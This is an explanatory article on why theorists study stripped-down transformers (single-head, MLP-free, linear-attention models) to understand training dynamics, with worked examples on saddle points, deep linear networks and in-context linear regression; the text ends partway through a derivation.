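# Why researchers study shallow, single-head, MLP-free transformers to understand training

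## What is inside a transformer, and what do researchers remove?

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. The design dates from 2017 and is the standard architecture for large language models. Its arithmetic is known because engineers specified it, but its training dynamics, meaning how its weights, and therefore its behaviour, change during training, are much harder to understand. A full-scale model, with the complete architecture, many layers and training on natural text, can have billions of weights that all change together, and nobody can solve the equations that govern those changes.

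Much of the theory therefore concerns simplified transformers. Researchers remove, merge or freeze some of the standard parts to make training simple enough to analyze by hand. The resulting models often have only one layer and one attention head.

### One token's path through the network

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) divides the transformer into an input stage, a stack of blocks and an output stage. The input stage looks up each token's embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers, in an embedding matrix $W_E$. Simple designs then add a vector that encodes the token's position, because attention scores would not otherwise depend on position. The result is a vector $x_i$ for the token at position $i$, such as $x_3$ for the third token in "the cat sat".

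The vector then enters a block, whose first main component is attention. An attention head is a unit that scores the tokens up to the current one for relevance and adds up information from them by those scores. It has a query matrix $W_Q$, a key matrix $W_K$ and a value matrix $W_V$, plus an output matrix $W_O$ that brings the result back to $d$ numbers. The current token supplies a query $W_Qx_i$, and each candidate token supplies a key $W_Kx_j$ and a value $W_Vx_j$. The score $s_{ij}$ is the dot product of query and key, scaled by the square root of their length $d_k$:

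$$s_{ij}=\frac{(W_Qx_i)^\top(W_Kx_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{s_{im}}},\qquad \text{head}(x)_i=W_O\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,W_Vx_j .$$

The middle formula is the softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one.

For example, let $d=d_k=2$ and let the three tokens have the vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. Suppose $W_Q$ has rows $(1,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, so the query for "sat" is $(2,-1)$. Suppose $W_K$ and $W_O$ leave vectors unchanged and $W_V$ doubles them. The dot products of the query with the three keys are 2, −1 and 1. Dividing these by $\sqrt2$ gives 1.41, −0.71 and 0.71, and the softmax turns them into weights of 0.62, 0.07 and 0.31. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(2,2)$, or $(1.85, 0.76)$. Most of the weight is on "the", whose key has the largest dot product with the query.

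A layer has several parallel heads, each with its own matrices. The original transformer had eight per layer, with $d=512$ and $d_k=64$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) show in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that running each head separately and adding the results is equivalent to the usual textbook description, in which the heads' outputs are joined end to end and multiplied by one large matrix. The block then adds that sum to the vector it started from. This step is called the residual connection. In the example, the vector for "sat" becomes $(1,1)+(1.85,0.76)=(2.85,1.76)$.

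Next comes the MLP, a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. In its textbook form it computes $W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1z+b_1)+b_2$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and another residual connection adds the outcome back. Ahead of both the attention layer and the MLP stands a normalisation step, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a trainable gain and offset. With $H$ heads, the whole block is

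$$r_i=x_i+\sum_{h=1}^{H}\text{head}_h(\text{norm}(x))_i,\qquad x_i'=r_i+\text{MLP}(\text{norm}(r_i)).$$

Only attention moves information between positions. After the last block, the output stage multiplies each position's vector by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

Current models vary the details. For example, the test models in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) follow the widespread Llama design. They use a simpler normalisation called RMSNorm, encode position by rotating queries and keys, and have an MLP of the form $W_{\text{down}}[\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x]$, which multiplies two transformed copies of the input entry by entry. The smallest has 24 blocks with 16 heads each and 360 million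 parameters, so even it is much larger than a one-layer, one-head model.

### Loss, gradient flow and saddle points

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For next-token prediction this is usually the cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. Where the target is a number, researchers mostly use the squared error instead. Gradient descent computes how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each weight and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which training becomes a differential equation:

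$$\frac{dW}{dt}=-\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}.$$

Theorists like this form because they can sometimes solve it exactly, but it is already a simplification. Practitioners typically train transformers with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the Optimization and Generalization of Two-Layer Transformers with Sign Gradient Descent* that most analyses cover plain gradient descent instead.

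Training stops wherever the gradient is zero. Such a fixed point may be a minimum or a saddle point, from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. For example, a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, might have the loss $L=\tfrac12(1-ab)^2$, which is smallest when $ab=1$. At $a=b=0$, both gradients are zero although the loss is 0.5. The loss falls if the weights start to grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs, so the origin is a saddle point.

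If training starts with both weights close to zero, at $a=b=0.01$, they grow slowly at first because each weight's growth rate is proportional to the other weight. The loss falls only from 0.50 to 0.49 by time 2.3, then reaches 0.125 by time 4.6 and about 0.00005 by time 6.9. The long flat stretch is a plateau, and the sudden fall after it happens without any sudden change in the data or the learning rule. Starting with weights a hundred times smaller would lengthen the plateau by 4.6 units, since the delay grows with the logarithm of the initial $1/a$.

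Transformers have this structure built in, because attention multiplies weight matrices by one another. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Focus and Dilution*, derive the gradient flow for a one-layer model that keeps its query and key matrices separate. With $G$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to the table of token-to-token scores, their equations for the two matrices amount to

$$\frac{dW_Q}{dt}=-W_KW_EG^\top W_E^\top,\qquad \frac{dW_K}{dt}=-W_QW_EGW_E^\top .$$

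When $W_K$ is near zero, $W_Q$ barely moves, and vice versa. $G$ depends on every weight in the model, so even this small system has no simple solution, and Chen and colleagues analyse it piece by piece. Near each fixed point, they replace the true equations with linear ones, which are accurate for a while and give the direction in which the weights will leave that point.

Some networks pass near several saddles in turn and learn something more complex after each. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) describes this pattern in several types of network, including one with linear attention, where each new stage can bring another head into use. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers have not settled how far this pattern explains why heads specialise in realistic transformers.

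### What researchers take out

Depth is usually the first thing to go. In a network with many layers, the gradient for an early weight runs through every later layer, and a one-layer model has no such chain. Elhage and colleagues go all the way down to zero layers, where the logits for a token with one-hot vector $t_i$ (a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks the token) are just $W_UW_Et_i$. Such a model can represent only how often one token follows another. With one layer of attention, and no MLP or normalisation, the logits become

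$$W_UW_Et_i+\sum_{h}\sum_{j\le i}a^h_{ij}\,W_UW_O^hW_V^hW_Et_j .$$

Every term is a path from an input token to the output, and researchers can inspect each path separately. Some abilities need more than one layer. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it, and they appeared in these attention-only models only with at least two layers.

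That formula assumes an attention-only model, one without MLPs, in which each block reduces to $x_i+\sum_h\text{head}_h(x)_i$. Leaving out the MLPs removes a nonlinearity whose gradient switches on and off as hidden units cross zero. It also removes about two-thirds of each block's weights. In the original transformer, each block has about 1.05 million weights in attention and 2.10 million in the MLP, and Elhage and colleagues give the same two-thirds share for MLPs in general. They say they left MLPs out partly because they had made little progress in understanding them.

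With one head, the sum over $h$ disappears and the output is $x_i+\text{head}(x)_i$. Several heads all learn from the same remaining error, so what one head learns changes what is left for the others. Using a single head removes this interaction. Li and colleagues use a single softmax head followed by a fixed linear layer, on inputs of two tokens.

Query and key matrices invite a merger, because a head's scores depend on them only through their product, as *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) spells out for the single-head case. Theorists often train one merged key-query matrix $W_{KQ}$ in place of $W_K^\top W_Q$, so that the score becomes

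$$s_{ij}=x_j^\top W_{KQ}\,x_i$$

up to scaling. The score is now linear in the trainable weights, and the product that made the origin a saddle in the two-weight example has gone from inside the score. (A trainable value matrix still multiplies the scores from outside, so a saddle can remain.) *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reaches the same form by setting the query matrix to the identity. Engineers do not merge the matrices in practice, and *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), which does, gives computing cost as the reason. At the original transformer's sizes, a head's separate matrices hold 65,536 numbers and a merged one would hold 262,144. The extra numbers also let the merged matrix represent scores that two narrow matrices cannot. Li and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic, and even where both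 versions can compute the same function, gradient descent need not reach it by the same route.

Softmax attention causes trouble of another sort. Raising one score lowers the weight on every other token, and the exponentials make averages over the data hard to compute. Linear attention drops the softmax and uses the raw scores as weights, usually divided by the number of context items $N$:

$$\text{head}(x)_i=\frac1N\sum_j\left(x_j^\top W_{KQ}\,x_i\right)W_Vx_j .$$

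Without the softmax, the output is a polynomial in the inputs, so the gradient depends on the data only through averages of products, which theorists can often calculate. *How Data Mixing Shapes In-Context Learning* (2025) uses linear attention for this reason. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) lists studies that simplify attention only partly, keeping the softmax but letting the scores depend on position alone, or on everything except position.

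Linear attention is attention without the softmax. Despite its name, it is a cubic function of its input. In the "the cat sat" example, where the raw scores are 2, −1 and 1, linear attention outputs $\tfrac13[2(2,0)-(0,2)+(2,2)]=(2,0)$. The weight on "cat" is negative, which is impossible with softmax. Doubling all three input vectors would double the output of a linear function to $(4,0)$. Here it quadruples the scores, because each score multiplies two inputs, and doubles the values, so the output is $(16,0)$.

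Other studies keep a matrix in the formula but do not train it, so the analyst does not have to track two layers that change in response to each other. *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (2026) fixes the value matrix to isolate how softmax attention learns. If the fixed value and output matrices are the identity, the head reduces to $\sum_ja_{ij}x_j$ and only the weights $a_{ij}$ can change. The theoretical part of *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) instead fixes the key matrix at zero, so every score is zero and every token gets the same weight. The head then computes $W_V\cdot\tfrac1i\sum_{j\le i}x_j$, the average of the vectors up to position $i$ multiplied by the value matrix, and only $W_V$ is left to learn.

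Researchers tend to remove positional encodings and normalisation with less comment. Without positional encodings, attention scores depend only on which tokens are present, so repeated tokens are interchangeable and a count of each token can replace the full sequence. Where order matters, one compromise is to add to each score a number that depends only on the distance between the two tokens. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) does this to keep position and content separate. Removing normalisation replaces $\text{norm}(x)$ with $x$, so gradients no longer include a division by the vector's own spread. Elhage and colleagues consider this change superficial because normalisation can be absorbed into neighbouring weights, up to a variable scaling factor.

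These cuts add up. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, study a transformer that must decide whether a string contains a certain symbol. They use one softmax head, one-hot vectors for tokens and no positional encoding, and they merge matrices until two trainable vectors are left, $\alpha$ for attention and $\beta$ for output. If $C_i$ is the number of times symbol $i$ occurs in the string, the entire model is

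$$f=\sum_i\beta_i\,\frac{C_ie^{\alpha_i}}{\sum_jC_je^{\alpha_j}}-1 .$$

The target is +1 if the symbol is present and −1 if it is absent. Suppose the symbol is 3, the string is 1, 1, 3, and $\beta$ is 2 for symbol 3 and zero elsewhere. With $\alpha=0$, the head spreads its weight evenly and the output is $2\cdot\tfrac13-1=-0.33$, which has the wrong sign. Raising $\alpha_3$ to $\ln20$ gives symbol 3 20/22 of the weight, and the output becomes 0.82. A theorist can write out the gradient for each of these numbers, and the model still uses softmax.

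### Synthetic data and in-context linear regression

Finally, researchers simplify the data. A gradient is an average over training examples, and nobody has a formula for that average on natural text. A researcher who chooses the data distribution may be able to derive one. Chen and colleagues generate sequences in which the next token repeats the current one with probability $\lambda$ and is otherwise drawn from fixed token frequencies $\pi$. The transition table is $P=\lambda I+(1-\lambda)\mathbf 1\pi^\top$, and in the limit of long sequences and many samples the gradient becomes an explicit expression in $P$, $\pi$ and the weights.

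The most common synthetic task in this literature is in-context linear regression. It is a numerical test of in-context learning, which means using examples in the prompt to do a task without any change to the weights. For example, a language model might see three English words with their French translations and then translate a fourth. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses the usual setup for the regression task. Each prompt contains $N$ pairs $(x_n,y_n)$ and a query $x_q$. Every $y_n$ equals $w^\top x_n$ for a hidden vector $w$, and the model must output $y_q=w^\top x_q$. Each prompt has a new random $w$, so memorising any single rule doesn't help.

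For a prompt with the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6) and the query 4, the hidden rule is multiplication by 3 and the answer is 12. Linear attention with merged matrices, after Zhang and colleagues start a few unneeded entries at zero (where they then stay), predicts

$$\hat y_q=\sum_{h=1}^{H}v_h\,\beta^\top M_hx_q,\qquad \beta=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}y_nx_n .$$

Here $v_h$ is the only number that still matters in head $h$'s value matrix, $M_h$ is the part of its merged key-query matrix that still matters, and $\beta$ now stands for the average product of inputs and outputs in the prompt. In the example $\beta=(3+12)/2=7.5$, so a single head with $v_hM_h=0.4$ predicts $0.4\cdot7.5\cdot4=12$. The value 0.4 is right for this prompt because the average squared input is 2.5, and $1/2.5=0.4$. The average squared input differs between prompts, so the trained weights must work well across all of them.

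## Why study a stripped-down model instead of the real one?

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) points out that researchers training a transformer know its architecture, data, loss and update rule, and can save every weight, activation and gradient. In many other complex systems, scientists have to infer the governing equations from observations. The paper concludes that a theory of deep learning is hard to develop because the training equations and natural data are complex, not because they are hidden.

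Saving every weight of a billion-weight model at each of 100,000 training steps would produce 100 trillion numbers, and researchers would still have to work out which of them mattered before they could explain how the model learned.

It is also hard to tell how much each part contributes to what the model learns, because all the parts train at once. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) points out that the weight a head puts on a token can change because the query and key matrices changed, or because the vectors they multiply changed. For example, an attention score $x_j^\top W_{KQ}\,x_i$ doubles if $W_{KQ}$ doubles, or if $W_{KQ}$ stays fixed and every token vector grows by a factor of 1.41. In a full-scale model both kinds of change happen together, and the MLPs in earlier layers also alter the token vectors. To separate these effects,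 Dong and colleagues freeze some parts at their random starting values and compare the resulting model with a fully trained one.

Some training experiments are much easier on a small model. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (November 2026) describes two on a one-layer transformer. In one, the experimenters started a new copy of the model every 50 training steps, froze its attention and trained only its MLP, to test whether what attention had learned so far helped the MLP memorise. With a full-scale model, each copy would need its own expensive training run. In the other, they switched the training data partway through, then built a hybrid from the new attention weights and the old MLP weights. If the MLP stores the memorised sequences, the hybrid should recall the old ones even though the current model has forgotten them. The swap is clean because the model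 has only one MLP. In GPT-3 (2020), which has 96 layers, replacing one MLP would change the input to every layer above it.

### Deep linear networks

A small model may also have training equations that can be solved. The best-known precedent is the deep linear network, which only multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn. It can compute only what a single matrix could, since a product of matrices is a matrix. But its training is nonlinear, because the gradient for each matrix depends on the other matrices.

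Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, solved the case of two matrices, $y=W_2W_1x$, trained by gradient flow on the squared error. They assumed inputs that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In suitable units of time, the equations are then

$$\frac{dW_1}{dt}=W_2^\top(\Sigma-W_2W_1),\qquad \frac{dW_2}{dt}=(\Sigma-W_2W_1)W_1^\top,$$

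where $\Sigma$ is the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. A standard tool of linear algebra, the singular value decomposition, breaks $\Sigma$ into modes. Each mode links one pattern in the input to one pattern in the output, and its singular value $s$ measures how strong the link is. If the starting weights line up with these patterns, the large system splits into a separate pair of equations for each mode:

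$$\frac{da}{dt}=b\,(s-ab),\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=a\,(s-ab).$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the mode's weights in the two layers. No other mode appears in the equations, so each one develops as if it were alone. (The earlier two-weight model with a saddle point at the origin is a single mode with $s=1$.) When $a$ and $b$ start out equal, their product $m=ab$ follows

$$m(t)=\frac{s}{1+(s/m_0-1)\,e^{-2st}},$$

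with $m_0$ for its starting value. This is an S-shaped curve that stays near zero, rises steeply and levels off at $s$.

Suppose a network has two inputs and must learn the outputs $2x_1+x_2$ and $x_1+2x_2$. The sum of the outputs is three times the sum of the inputs, and the difference between the outputs equals the difference between the inputs, so the task has a sum mode with $s=3$ and a difference mode with $s=1$. If both modes start at $m_0=0.001$, the formula gives the following course of training.

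| Time | Sum mode (target 3) | Difference mode (target 1) | Output for input (1, 0) (target (2, 1)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | (0.00, 0.00) |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.01 | (0.18, 0.17) |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 | (1.50, 1.45) |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 | (1.64, 1.36) |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.96 | (1.98, 1.02) |

At time 2 the network has the total almost right but splits it nearly evenly between the two outputs. It learns the correct split later. The sum mode is half learned at time 1.33 and the difference mode at 3.45. Saxe and colleagues found that the time to learn a mode is generally proportional to $1/s$, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the network learns modes with larger singular values first.

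This order comes from having two layers. *Position: Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares layered models with a linear model that has one layer of weights. In the one-layer model, each mode follows $s(1-e^{-t})$, with no initial delay. Both modes in the example would be half learned at time 0.69 and 86% learned at time 2.

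The exact solution assumes a special starting point, so Saxe and colleagues tested it on networks that did not meet that assumption. They trained a linear network from small random weights, and a nonlinear network with a tanh hidden layer, on 32 input patterns with 1,000 output features each. The formula approximated both reasonably well, although the networks tended to learn somewhat later than it predicted. They warned that the agreement with the nonlinear network probably depends on the problem.

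### Three aims

Researchers who strip down transformers usually want to prove that training converges, predict a measured curve, or reverse-engineer the circuit that training produces. These aims require different simplifications.

A convergence proof has to account for how the loss changes throughout training. To make this easier, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, removed the softmax from a one-layer model and merged its query matrix with its key matrix and its value matrix with its output matrix. The simplified model could still do in-context linear regression. They proved that gradient flow from a suitable random start reaches the lowest possible loss, even though the loss surface is not bowl-shaped (convex).

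Song, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Gradient Descent Dynamics of Transformers*, kept the softmax and several heads but left out the MLP and normalisation. They wanted to know how attention affects training, and they noted that standard analyses of MLPs already existed. They proved that, under certain starting conditions, the loss shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step. However, the proof requires the length of the token vectors times the number of heads to be at least the number of tokens in the training set. With eight heads and 1,000 training sequences of 100 tokens, each token's vector would need at least 12,500 entries, compared with 512 in the original transformer. The guarantee also holds when only the value matrices are trained, so it does not explain how heads learn where to attend. To study that, Song and colleagues had to analyse the query and key matrices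 separately, and with softmax attention they could no longer guarantee convergence to the best solution.

A model can be cruder if it only has to predict when a network learns something. Nam and colleagues study a network that learns many skills at once. Each skill is telling whether a particular small set of input bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and some skills come up in training much more often than others. Their model has the answer for each skill built in as a feature, so it only has to learn how strongly to use each feature, through a product of two weights like $ab$ above. After they calibrated the model on one skill, it accurately predicted when a two-layer ReLU network would learn the others as training time, data or network size increased. The model cannot explain how the network discovers the features, since it has them from the start, but it suggests that sudden jumps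 in ability can come from the layered structure alone.

Reverse-engineering starts from the trained weights, so the equations of training do not need to be solvable. Elhage and colleagues could therefore keep the softmax, separate query and key matrices and multiple heads in their attention-only models. They started with the simplest possible models because modern language models are so large and complex, and they hoped to find simple algorithmic patterns that they could later look for in larger models. The softmax is less of a problem here than in a proof, because once a model has processed a piece of text, a researcher can record the attention weights and hold them fixed, which makes the rest of an attention-only model without normalisation linear. An MLP would still be nonlinear, but Elhage and colleagues call the absence of MLPs a major weakness of their work.

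Whether a simplification is suitable depends on the aim of the study. Removing the softmax helps with a proof, but it would be a poor choice for studying what attention heads do in an ordinary language model.

### The hydrogen atom of deep learning

Simon and colleagues compare solvable models of learning to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom. Physicists can calculate how these two systems behave, and use them to build intuition about systems that are too complicated to solve. Simon and colleagues argue that researchers can likewise study a solvable network to learn which phenomena and mechanisms to look for in a realistic one. They add that any complete theory of deep learning would have to cover the solvable cases too.

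Comparing toy models to the hydrogen atom overstates how well they represent full-scale models. Hydrogen is a real atom, and the laws that govern it also govern heavier atoms. A transformer with linear attention and no MLP is trained by the same gradient rule as a full-scale model, but it lacks some of the parts that the rule acts on.

Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the set of solvable models is incomplete. Deep linear networks have nonlinear training but can only compute linear functions. The other standard solvable model is a network approximated as linear in its weights, close to their starting values. It can compute nonlinear functions, but its internal features do not develop during training. Researchers have also solved some models that are nonlinear in both respects, including a few models of attention. Simon and colleagues write that each of these captures part of nonlinear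 learning, but no unified framework has emerged. Finding one is among the ten open problems they list. They also expect the eventual theory of realistic networks to fail in many small or handcrafted cases, so small models may have peculiarities that reveal little about large ones.

### What if the missing part matters?

The most obvious objection to studying a stripped-down model is that researchers may remove the part that matters. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett found that something they had removed did matter. Their linear-attention model learned in-context regression but failed when the inputs in a prompt came from a different distribution than in training. The earlier regression example shows why. A head with $v_hM_h=0.4$ gives the right answer of 12 for the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6) and the query 4. If the pairs are (2, 6) and (4, 12) instead, the hidden rule is still multiplication by 3, but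 the head predicts 48 because the average squared input has quadrupled while the factor of 0.4 has stayed fixed.

Training the linear model on prompts with varied input distributions did not fix the problem. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett also trained large transformers with the usual nonlinear parts on the same kind of task, and these performed better, especially after varied training. The large models differed from the linear one in several ways, so we can't tell from this comparison which missing part made the difference.

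Advocates of small models reply that researchers should treat a simplification as a hypothesis and test it on larger models. Nam and colleagues concede that some phenomena may require nonlinear activations, but they want theorists to find out how much layered linear models can explain before assuming that nonlinearity is needed. They cite grokking, in which a network begins to do well on new examples long after it has fitted its training data. Researchers at first linked grokking to peculiarities of algorithmic data, but later used simpler models to explain it through training dynamics.

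Theorists often train attention and the output layer in separate phases, but it is not obvious which order best imitates ordinary training. Han and Ghoshdastidar tested their own version of this simplification by comparing several schedules on regression, language recognition and in-context learning tasks. In most cases, the best results came from a three-phase schedule in which the output layer takes one gradient step before attention takes one. They propose this schedule as a potentially reasonable simplification, a modest claim given that they compared only shallow transformers.

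A more direct way to test a simplification is to put the missing parts back. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) studied how a two-layer model learns to combine general statistics about which character follows which with patterns specific to one sequence. They froze the embeddings and most of the value and output matrices at random values, because learning good representations may involve complicated dynamics. They also fixed the query matrices, left out normalisation and replaced the MLP with a single linear layer. When they restored a nonlinear MLP and normalisation and trained all the weights, they got similar results. This supports these simplifications for that task, but leaves open what would happen with many more layers or with natural text.

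The advocates claim less about language models as a whole. Elhage and colleagues argue that attention-only models can explain portions of large models, because some circuits in large models consist mainly of attention heads, including induction heads. But MLPs hold most of the weights and many heads interact with them, so Elhage and colleagues estimate that researchers could understand less than one-third of the weights without studying MLPs. Simon and colleagues expect that building up to large language models will take considerable time, and hope for useful theories of single components or settings in the meantime. One such theory already lets engineers tune the learning rate on a narrow model and reuse it on a wider, more expensive one.

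## What happens when one layer of linear attention is trained?

For one layer of linear attention trained on in-context linear regression, researchers know what the trained layer computes and have proved that training reaches that solution from suitable initial weights. For the simplest kind of input, they also have a formula for the layer's output at every moment of training. As before, a prompt holds $N$ pairs $(x_n,y_n)$ and a query $x_q$. The correct output for each input $x$ is $w^\top x$, where $w$ is a hidden vector and $x$ has $D$ entries.

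### A step of gradient descent inside the layer

A statistician would solve such a prompt by fitting a linear rule $\hat w$ to the pairs. One way to do this is gradient descent on the average squared error, $\frac{1}{2N}\sum_n(\hat w^\top x_n-y_n)^2$. Starting from $\hat w=0$, a single step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$\hat w=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{n=1}^N y_nx_n=\eta\beta,\qquad \hat y_q=\eta\,\beta^\top x_q .$$

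A linear attention head predicts $v\,\beta^\top Mx_q$, so if $vM=\eta I$, its prediction is identical to that of one gradient descent step from zero with step size $\eta$. This equivalence is the core of a construction in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023). It also explains why the head with $vM=0.4$ in the earlier example output 12 for the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6) and the query 4. The gradient at zero is −7.5, so a step of size 0.4 moves the slope to 3, and $3\cdot4=12$. The model's own weights don't change, and the fitted slope exists only implicitly, in the numbers that pass through the layer.

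In the construction, each context token is an input stacked on top of its output, and the query token has a zero where its output would be. The query and key matrices keep the input part of a token and erase the rest, so the score between a context token and the query token is $x_n^\top x_q$. The value matrix keeps only the output part and flips its sign. In the example, the scores are 4 and 8 and the values are −3 and −6, so the sum of the values weighted by their scores is −60. The output matrix multiplies this by $\eta/N=0.2$ to give −12, and flipping the sign gives 12.

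The sign flips let the layer update the context tokens in the same pass, by subtracting the fitted rule's prediction from each $y_n$. With $\eta=0.2$, the first step moves the rule only to 1.5 and leaves residuals of 1.5 and 3 in the two context tokens. A second layer with the same weights would fit those residuals and bring the rule to 2.25. A stack of $K$ layers can therefore carry out $K$ steps.

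A construction proves only that suitable weights exist. To see what training produces, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer with the Adam optimiser on continually generated prompts, each with ten pairs of ten-entry inputs. They compared it with a constructed layer whose learning rate they had tuned on 10,000 tasks. The two layers had the same loss and made almost the same predictions. Their weights also looked the same apart from a scale factor, which is arbitrary because doubling $v$ and halving $M$ doesn't change the layer's output. When the researchers corrected for that factor and averaged the two sets of weights, the resulting layer performed just as well. Together, these results are stronger evidence that the layers implement the same algorithm than a match in loss alone, since two different algorithms can have the same average error.

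Deeper models followed the construction less closely. Trained models with several layers generally did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. They matched a modified form of gradient descent well, in which every layer also transforms the inputs to make the regression problem easier. Von Oswald and colleagues suggested that in-context learning in language models relies on similar mechanisms, but they expected their results to explain only a limited part of it.

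### Proof that training gets there

The convergence proof by Zhang, Frei and Bartlett rules out training runs that get stuck, which a handful of successful runs can't do. The proof assumes that the layer has one head with merged matrices and that the supply of training prompts is unlimited. It also assumes that the inputs come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and a fixed covariance matrix $\Lambda$, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. The entries of the hidden vector $w$ must be independent standard Gaussians, and the outputs must contain no noise.

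The proof also requires particular starting values. The number $v$ starts small and positive, and $M$ starts as a random matrix multiplied by its own transpose, scaled so that its overall size equals $v$. This makes the layer's first, tiny predictions lean towards the right answers, much like giving the two weights in the earlier saddle-point example the same sign. The starting scale must also stay below a limit, which is about 0.93 for four-entry inputs with independent entries of variance 1 and prompts of 31 pairs. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett left other random starts for future work.

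The difficulty is the saddle point where $v$ and $M$ are both zero. The key step of the proof shows that the squared norm of the gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the gap between the current loss and its minimum. Where this inequality holds, training cannot stall before it reaches the minimum. It cannot hold at the saddle point, so the conditions on the initial weights must ensure that training stays away from that point.

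At the end of training, the product of the weights is

$$vM=\Gamma^{-1},\qquad \Gamma=\Big(1+\frac1N\Big)\Lambda+\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{N}I,$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of the variances of the input entries. If the entries are independent with variance 1, then $\Gamma^{-1}$ is the identity matrix times $1/(1+\frac{D+1}{N})$, and the trained layer is von Oswald and colleagues' construction with that number as its learning rate. For $D=4$ and $N=31$ it is $31/36$, or about 0.86.

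With unequal variances, the trained layer improves on a plain gradient step by learning, in effect, a separate learning rate for each direction. If the first of two entries has variance 4, the second has variance 1, and the prompts are long, then $\beta$ is close to $(4w_1,w_2)$. No single learning rate can turn that into $(w_1,w_2)$, but the matrix $\Gamma^{-1}$ can, because it multiplies the first entry by about a quarter and the second by about one.

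The factor is 0.86 rather than 1 because $\beta$ is a noisy estimate when it comes from only 31 pairs, and scaling it down lowers the average error. But the factor is fixed once training ends, so the layer would still predict only 86% of the right answer on a prompt with a million pairs, where $\beta$ would be almost exact. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett found that the error shrinks roughly as $1/M_{\text{test}}+1/N^2$, where $M_{\text{test}}$ is the number of pairs in the test prompt. Longer test prompts therefore cannot fully make up for short training prompts.

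### Why a change in the inputs breaks the solution

With long prompts, the trained layer still predicts well if the outputs are noisy, if $w$ is far from anything in training, or if the query comes from a different distribution than the other inputs. It fails when the inputs in the context change scale, as in the earlier example with doubled inputs. Multiplying those inputs by $c$ multiplies the prediction by $c^2$. Ordinary least squares avoids this error because it estimates the covariance from the prompt, while the attention layer uses the covariance of its training data, which is stored in its weights.

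Training on prompts with varied covariances does not help, because the layer still applies one matrix to all of them. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett analyzed a case in which each entry's variance is drawn anew for every prompt from an exponential distribution with mean 1. With very long prompts, the trained layer's average prediction is then one-third of the right answer. Prompts with large variances produce the largest errors, so training leads to a small learning rate that suits them but makes the layer underestimate the answer on most others.

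For comparison, the researchers trained larger transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on inputs with 20 entries. A model trained with one fixed covariance could handle moderately varied ones, but failed when the researchers multiplied the variances by four or nine. Even after training on varied covariances, the models did not match least squares at a factor of nine. The larger models' error also jumped when a test prompt was longer than the training prompts, perhaps because training had never updated the positional encodings for the extra positions. The one-layer model has no positional encodings, so studying it could not have revealed this problem.

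### A two-layer network with cubic inputs

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett's theorem shows what training converges to, but not how long it takes. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single head from ten random starts, some runs made virtually no progress for a long time before the loss suddenly dropped, which they did not explain. Zhang, Singh and colleagues later solved the training dynamics of a closely related layer with a merged key-query matrix.

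Their solution starts by rewriting the layer's prediction. For inputs with two entries, one head computes

$$v\,\beta^\top Mx_q=v\,(M_{11}\beta_1x_{q,1}+M_{12}\beta_1x_{q,2}+M_{21}\beta_2x_{q,1}+M_{22}\beta_2x_{q,2}).$$

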